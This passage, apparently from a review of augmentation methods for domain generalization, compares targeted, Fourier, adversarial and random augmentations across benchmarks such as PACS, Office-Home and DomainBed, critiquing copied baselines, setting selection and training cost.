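The model of Ilse and colleagues treats everything the domain causes as style. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, object that some features vary between domains but predict the label in all of them. In iWildCam, each of the 243 training cameras photographs one fixed place. Whether that place has two trees or three is irrelevant to the label, but its habitat matters because an African elephant is much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. If the animal is blurred, the habitat may be necessary for recognizing it.

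A targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious features that depend on the domain and preserves the useful ones. Generic augmentations such as flips change neither, while domain-invariant augmentations are designed to randomize both.

Gao and colleagues analyse the difference using linear regression. When there are few training domains, useful and spurious features can be correlated by chance, and collecting more images from the same domains does not remove the correlation. They prove that ERM generalizes poorly when there are fewer training domains than dimensions of domain-dependent features.

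For example, suppose the task is to predict a habitat score that is 1 at one camera and −1 at another, and a background detail happens to have the same two values. The model receives the habitat and the detail as features, each with independent noise of variance 0.25. Least squares gives each feature a weight of 0.44, because combining two noisy copies of the same signal reduces the noise. At a new camera where the habitat is 1 and the detail is −1, the average prediction is 0. If training randomizes the detail, the habitat gets a weight of 0.8 and the average prediction there is 0.8. If training randomizes both features, both weights are 0 and the model predicts 0 for every input.

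Gao and colleagues designed a different augmentation for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Augmentation | Previous best | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that has also seen its species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Randomly vary the colours of the tissue stain | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | Paste the call into a recording from the same region and vary the microphone gain | 31.8 | 37.8 |

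The stain result is the largest because stain colour differs between hospitals and is spuriously correlated with tumours in the training data. All three augmentations require information that is not in the labels, such as the animal's outline or the region where a recording was made. The 2025 follow-ups, Frequency-Pixel Connect and D-GAP, replace much of this information with general mixing rules, but they need images from the target domain.

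Ilse and colleagues want a classifier to ignore the landscape behind a cow, whereas Gao and colleagues want it to use the habitat around an elephant. Both can be right, because what counts as content depends on where people will use the model. Savanna is good evidence for an elephant in images from a new camera in the wild, but poor evidence in zoo photographs. The training images alone are not enough to determine what counts as content.

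### Viewpoint, shape and background

Changing amplitudes leaves the peaks of every wave where they were, so it cannot reproduce many domain shifts. In the row 4, 2, 0, 2, all the phases are zero, so every wave peaks at the first pixel. No choice of amplitudes can make another pixel brighter than the first, so none can produce 2, 4, 2, 0, which is the same row moved one pixel to the right. For the same reason, amplitude mix cannot turn a dog's head, show a car from behind or place a cow in front of sand dunes. This may be another reason why FACT gained so little on Office-Home, whose domains differ partly in viewpoint.

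Covering these shifts requires alterations that directly change geometry or background. On the rotated digits of Ilse and colleagues, random rotation raised accuracy from 75.4% to 96.1% when the target angle was 0 degrees and from 79.6% to 95.9% when it was 90. CrossGrad did worse than label-gradient perturbation on end angles like these. Pasting animals onto other backgrounds produces combinations of animal and background that amplitude changes cannot. But neither rotation nor pasting can show the far side of an object, because a single photograph does not contain it.

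A loss gradient can also produce new shapes if it adjusts positions instead of pixel values. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) learn a small set of vectors that displace the 3D points recorded by laser scanners on cars, deforming objects so that a fixed network makes errors on them. They then train a new network on scenes with deformed objects. The vectors are the same for the whole dataset, so they cannot fit a separate noise pattern to each object.

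Two constraints keep the shapes plausible. Each point can move only along the line between it and the scanner, which preserves what is visible from the scanner's position, and neighbouring points move together, which keeps surfaces smooth. Lehner and colleagues report substantially better results on unusual vehicles, including old and damaged cars. But the constraints do not ensure that a deformed car still looks like a car. One version of the method deforms the object to make the network classify it as something else, such as a person, and the label stays correct only if the deformation is mild enough that the object is still recognizably a car.

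## How large the gains are when methods are compared on equal terms

Papers that propose a method usually report its gain over their own ERM baseline, so gains are hard to compare across papers. Xu and colleagues' 2021 paper on FACT compares gradient, generator and Fourier methods in the same tables. On Digits-DG, CrossGrad gained 2.1 points over ERM, DDAIG 3.9, L2A-OT 4.4 and FACT 7.8. FACT also uses a teacher and a consistency loss, which might have helped the other methods too. About half of FACT's lead over L2A-OT comes from one target, SYN, where it scored 7.1 points more.

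The methods are much closer on Office-Home, where CrossGrad scored 0.3 points less than ERM, while DDAIG scored 0.8 points more, L2A-OT 0.9 and FACT 1.8. CrossGrad's average is lower only because of clipart, where it scored 49.4 and ERM scored 52.7. It beat ERM by 0.4 to 1.0 points on the other three domains.

### Copied scores, reruns and choices of settings

These tables combine Xu and colleagues' own experiments with older results. The rows for CrossGrad and DDAIG repeat figures that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, so any difference in code or training between the two groups looks like a difference between methods. Xu and colleagues also reran two other competing methods, which gives an idea of how large such differences can be.

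Xu and colleagues reran RSC, which uses gradients to decide which features to switch off during training. The RSC paper reports 85.15 on PACS with a ResNet-18, but the rerun, with the same code and settings, reached only 82.40. With a ResNet-50, the score fell from 87.83 to 85.20. FACT scored 84.51 with the ResNet-18, which is 2.1 points above the rerun but 0.6 below the published result. Xu and colleagues suspect that different hardware caused the gap. Hardware can't fully explain it if it affects all datasets alike, because their RSC score on Office-Home was within 0.1 points of the earlier figure.

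The other competing method, JiGen, trains a network both to classify images and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from them. Its score on Office-Home rose from 61.20 to 63.67 in the rerun. Both methods' scores changed by about 2.5 points or more on one benchmark, which is more than CrossGrad's gain over ERM on Digits-DG or any method's gain on Office-Home.

Papers can go on reusing a copied score for years. In the table by Zheng and colleagues, AdvST leads RandAug (short for RandAugment) by almost 20 points on PACS with photographs as the source. The RandAug score comes from *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cugu, Mancini and colleagues, 2022), where training ran for 30 epochs in batches of 128. AdvST trained for 50 epochs in batches of 32. If an epoch means one pass through the source images in both cases, AdvST's network received 6.7 times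 as many updates, so some of the gap may not come from augmentation. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats the RandAug score next to that of a new method, which also trained for 50 epochs in batches of 32.

The choice of settings can also favour a method. FACT uses different values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ on PACS and Office-Home. The 2026 bi-level paper shows how accuracy on SYN, one of its test domains, varies with four settings, and its method uses the values that work best on SYN. If these results guided the choice, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. At least one competing method in the FACT tables, MASF, had a similar advantage, because its scores, which are marked with a dagger, come from the networks that did best on the test images.

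Random variation between runs is a smaller problem for the largest gains. FACT's results on PACS are averages over three runs. If we treat the four held-out domains as independent, ERM's average varies by about 0.4 points from run to run and FACT's by about 0.2, so this variation can't explain FACT's gain of 4.6 points. It could explain many of the differences of a few tenths of a point between versions of the same method. But repeated runs with fixed settings measure only the randomness of training, not luck in choosing the settings.

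### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods under the same conditions. It contains seven datasets, nine algorithms (including ERM) and the three rules for selecting settings described in the benchmark section. For each algorithm and held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, trains a network with each, and uses the selection rule to choose one. The entire study was repeated three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks in total.

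On all DomainBed datasets except the two MNIST ones, every algorithm, including the ERM baseline, uses a pretrained ResNet-50 and the same standard augmentations: random crops, flips, colour changes, and a 10% chance of conversion to greyscale. ERM therefore already trains with some of the colour and contrast variation that style augmentation is meant to supply.

With settings chosen on held-back source images, ERM averaged 67.0 over the seven datasets, and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

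ERM even beat the best published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found on each of four datasets. On Office-Home, ERM scored 67.5, against 65.5 for the published result, whose score on each domain matches DDAIG's in the FACT table. This comparison is not on equal terms either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list ERM's larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning among the likely reasons for its lead, and they accept that other methods might also improve with the same treatment.

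CrossGrad, ADA and amplitude mix are not among the nine algorithms. The most similar method tested is Mixup, applied here to pairs of images from different domains. It scored 1.5 points higher than ERM on Office-Home and 1.4 points lower on PACS, and its overall score was 67.1.

Xu and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 on PACS, so FACT's results there can be roughly compared with DomainBed's. FACT gained 4.1 points over their ERM, but DomainBed's ERM scored 1.6 points higher than theirs, which would cut the gain to 2.5 points. The two studies differ in more than the baseline, but this suggests that a well-tuned ERM would remove part of FACT's lead, though not all of it.

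The way settings are chosen matters almost as much as the method. On PACS, ERM scored 83.3 when DomainBed chose the settings using held-out source domains, 85.7 when it used held-out images from all source domains, and 87.1 when it used images from the target domain. A paper that chose its own settings using target images but copied the ERM score based on source images could therefore report a gain of 1.4 points for a method no better than ERM.

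*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate what existing methods can do, because the networks that are most accurate on held-back source images are often not the most accurate on the target. The paper attributes this to misleading correlations that the held-back images share with the training images. For example, a network that recognizes horses by the grass will also do well on held-back photographs of horses on grass, so the selection rule may choose it.

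The objection about selection is correct, but it applies to ERM too. When DomainBed chose settings using the target domain, ERM's overall average rose to 68.9, and the best alternative reached only 69.4. On Colored MNIST, however, invariant risk minimization, which is designed to learn features that work with the same classifier in every domain, rose from 51.8 to 70.2, while ERM rose from 52.0 to 58.5. Poor selection can therefore hide a large gain when a correlation reverses at test time, as in Colored MNIST, but it does not explain why the alternatives gained so little on PACS or Office-Home.

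### Random augmentations as rivals

ERM with mild augmentation is a weak baseline for a method that mainly produces additional images. A fairer baseline would also add altered images, but without using a gradient to create them. Cugu and colleagues made this comparison on PACS. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs and tested it on the other three domains, using training settings from earlier work without adjusting them for each benchmark.

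| Training on photographs | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.6 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| ME-ADA | 55.6 | 28.9 | 24.6 | 36.4 |
| AugMix | 63.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 40.8 |
| RandAug | 67.8 | 28.9 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Random corruptions | 67.2 | 30.3 | 43.8 | 47.1 |

ME-ADA gained 3.1 points over ERM, all of it from cartoons. RandAug gained 11.2 points, and random corruptions gained the most, 13.8. To apply random corruptions, Cugu and colleagues randomly chose one of 22 alterations for each image. Nineteen come from ImageNet-C, a robustness test like CIFAR-10-C. The other three use the Fourier transform. One sets all amplitudes to the same value, one multiplies all phases by a random factor below 1, and one removes low frequencies.

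ME-ADA also lowered accuracy on photographs from 98.5 to 96.5, while RandAug raised it to 99.2. The standard deviations reach 5 points on sketches, but they are too small to explain RandAug's 8.2-point lead over ME-ADA. The three Fourier alterations are mixed in with 19 others, so the comparison doesn't show how much they contribute. A last component, which trains the network to attend to the same regions of the original and the corrupted image, added 1.1 points to the average.

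*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* extends the comparison to digits and DomainNet, though all the reservations about copied scores still apply. RandAug leads ADA by 11.8 points on digits, 6.8 on PACS and 2.0 on DomainNet. ADA beats RandAug on only one of the 12 target domains, the infographics in DomainNet, by 0.2 points, and they tie on USPS.

One likely reason is that ADA's images stay too close to the source. In a two-dimensional plot of digit features by Zheng and colleagues, most of ADA's images lay close to the MNIST originals, while AdvST's spread over much of the area that the target domains occupied. Such plots can distort distances, but this one is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' criticism that ADA's penalty restricts the search too much.

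The paper's own method, BiSDG, had the highest average on all three benchmarks, with 82.7 on digits, 65.3 on PACS and 28.3 on DomainNet. It led AdvST, the runner-up, by 2.6, 1.2 and 1.2 points. BiSDG builds five artificial domains from the source, each with its own set of three standard augmentations, such as rotation, translation and shear. A small extra network summarizes a batch of images from one domain and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features.

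This summary may give BiSDG an advantage over the other methods. According to the paper's formulas, the prediction for an image depends on the other images in its batch. If this also holds at test time, BiSDG uses unlabelled images from the target to adjust itself, which ADA and RandAug do not. Testing one image at a time would show how much this matters.

BiSDG also provides some evidence for gradient-based perturbations. Its training searches for the small pixel change that most alters the network's prediction, and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Without this penalty, accuracy on digits fell from 82.7 to 79.2. Pixel perturbations may therefore be more useful when added to standard augmentations than when used instead of them.

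### Large pretrained backbones

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and their pretraining, if any, was on ImageNet. Saito and Hotta tested Fourier augmentation on a much stronger network in their street-scene experiments. Their baseline was trained on GTA5 using Rein, a method for fine-tuning large pretrained models, and DINOv2-Large, an image model pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Adding FACT lowered the score from 64.2 to 63.2, as described earlier. The score fell on all three sets of real images, by 1.4 points on Cityscapes, 1.2 on Mapillary and 0.2 on BDD100K.

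The comparison is fair in that every method starts from the same network and uses the same fine-tuning procedure. But FACT had only one source domain here, so all the amplitudes it mixed came from the same video game. The table also gives single scores without standard deviations, so a one-point difference is uncertain.

Changing the amplitude can improve the score with such a network. A version of Saito and Hotta's method that weakens only the low-frequency amplitudes, equally in all colour channels, added 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the full method. The choice of pretrained network had a much larger effect. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the unaugmented baseline scored 57.7, which is 6.5 points lower. More data helped about as much as augmentation. Adding the SYNTHIA scenes raised the baseline by 1.1 points, and Saito and Hotta's method added another 1.1 with both datasets.

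As with ImageNet pretraining on PACS, the target is not strictly unseen here, because DINOv2 has probably learned from many photographs of streets. The network may only need to retain what it learned about real streets while it learns the labels from game images. Mixing the amplitudes of game images adds no training signal for retaining it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment with two networks of the same size, only one of which was pretrained on street photographs.

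### Stronger networks and more sources

The gain from PAPT++, the method that tunes an image generator against the classifier, depends heavily on the baseline. Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind FACT) trained on each of the four PACS domains alone and averaged the results. With a ResNet-18, ERM scored 49.3 and PAPT++ 73.4, a gain of 24.1 points. With a ResNet-50, ERM scored 66.9 and PAPT++ 79.4, a smaller but still large gain of 12.5 points.

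Network size probably doesn't explain all of the 17.6-point gap between the two ERM scores. In the FACT group's multi-source tests, moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised ERM by only 4.1 points. The two rows may come from experiments with different training recipes. Other papers report single-source ERM averages on PACS from 46.1 to 60.7, a wider spread than most methods' gains.

Averages also hide how much a method's gain depends on the source domain. With a ResNet-50, PAPT++ raised accuracy from 48.1 to 74.5 when the source was photographs, but when the source was art it scored 79.2, slightly below ERM's 79.9.

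Additional real domains can replace much of what augmentation provides. On Office-Home, again with a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 54.5 with one source domain and 67.0 with three. PAPT++ averaged 65.4 with one source and 72.4 with three, so its gain over ERM fell from 10.9 points to 5.4. ERM with three sources also did slightly better than PAPT++ with one. These averages are comparable because they weight each target equally, but three sources also contain about three times as many images. CrossGrad's gains on speech also shrank as the number of speakers grew.

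The table collects the main comparisons. The scores are accuracies, except for street scenes, where they are mean intersection over union.

| Test | Date | Backbone | Protocol | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 2021 | Small convolutional network | Three sources, rivals' scores from earlier papers | ERM 73.7, CrossGrad 75.8, DDAIG 77.6, L2A-OT 78.1, FACT 81.5 |
| Office-Home | 2021 | Pretrained ResNet | Three sources, most rivals' scores from earlier papers | ERM 64.7, CrossGrad 64.4, DDAIG 65.5, L2A-OT 65.6, FACT 66.6 |
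| DomainBed, seven datasets | 2020 | ResNet-50, small network for MNIST | 20 random settings per method and target, whole study run three times | ERM 67.0, Mixup 67.1, CORAL 67.2 |
| PACS from photographs | 2022 | ResNet-18 | One source, one training recipe | ERM 33.3, ME-ADA 36.4, RandAug 44.6, random corruptions 47.1 |
| Digits from MNIST | 2026 | LeNet | One source, rivals' scores from earlier papers | ERM 49.3, ADA 54.6, RandAug 66.4, AdvST 80.1, BiSDG 82.7 |
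| DomainNet from real images | 2026 | ResNet-18 | One source, rivals' scores from earlier papers | ADA 24.3, RandAug 26.3, AdvST 27.1, BiSDG 28.3 |
| Street scenes from GTA5 | 2025 | DINOv2-Large | One source, same fine-tuning for all | Baseline 64.2, FACT 63.2, weakened low frequencies 65.6 |
| PACS, each domain as source | 2026 | ResNet-18 | One source, no target data in selection | ERM 49.3, PAPT++ 73.4 |
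| PACS, each domain as source | 2026 | ResNet-50 | One source, no target data in selection | ERM 66.9, PAPT++ 79.4 |

### Training cost

The Fourier transform itself adds very little computation. Amplitude mix needs one forward and one inverse transform for each colour channel. A transform of $N$ pixels is usually estimated to take $5N\log_2N$ operations, so the six transforms for a three-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels take about 24 million. One training pass of the same image through a ResNet-18 takes about 11 billion, more than 400 times as many.

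Xu and colleagues describe FACT's training as efficient because it has no adversarial steps. It still takes much more computation than ERM, because it also trains on the altered images and runs the teacher. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. For each original image, FACT needs two full training passes, one on the original and one on the altered version, and two forward passes through the teacher, which is about 2.7 times the work of ERM. The timings in *D-GAP* give a similar ratio of 2.6. Amplitude mix without the teacher should take about twice as long as ERM, as would any method that trains on one altered copy of each image.

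CrossGrad trains two networks, each on original and perturbed inputs, so it needs at least four passes where ERM needs one. This fits what Piratla and colleagues measured, which was roughly 3.3 to 4.4 times the compute of ERM.

Methods that search for the worst case need many gradient steps per image. In the digit experiments, ADA took 15 steps on 10,000 images in each of four rounds. That makes 600,000 gradient computations, the same number as in 60 epochs of ordinary training on the source. ADA can reuse the images afterwards, but AdvST repeats its search in every epoch. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each search step takes about as much computation as an update of the classifier. AdvST uses 20 steps on digits and 50 on PACS, so it would take about 21 and 51 times as long as training without the search. Zheng and colleagues suggest stopping the search once the loss has nearly stopped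 rising, or running it on several batches in parallel.

PAPT++ also needs compute to run an image generator. On Office-Home, it generates 8,320 training images over eight rounds, with 50 denoising steps per image, and trains the classifier for another 20 epochs in each round.

Giving ERM the same amount of computation would make the comparison fairer, but it might not change the results much. PACS has only 1,670 photographs, and a ResNet-18 that Cugu and colleagues trained on them for 30 epochs already classified 98.5% of test photographs correctly. Fifty times as many passes over the same images would probably do little to improve its accuracy on sketches. RandAug would make better use of the extra training because it can produce new variants of the images in every epoch, and a long RandAug run would be harder for AdvST to beat than the published 30-epoch score.
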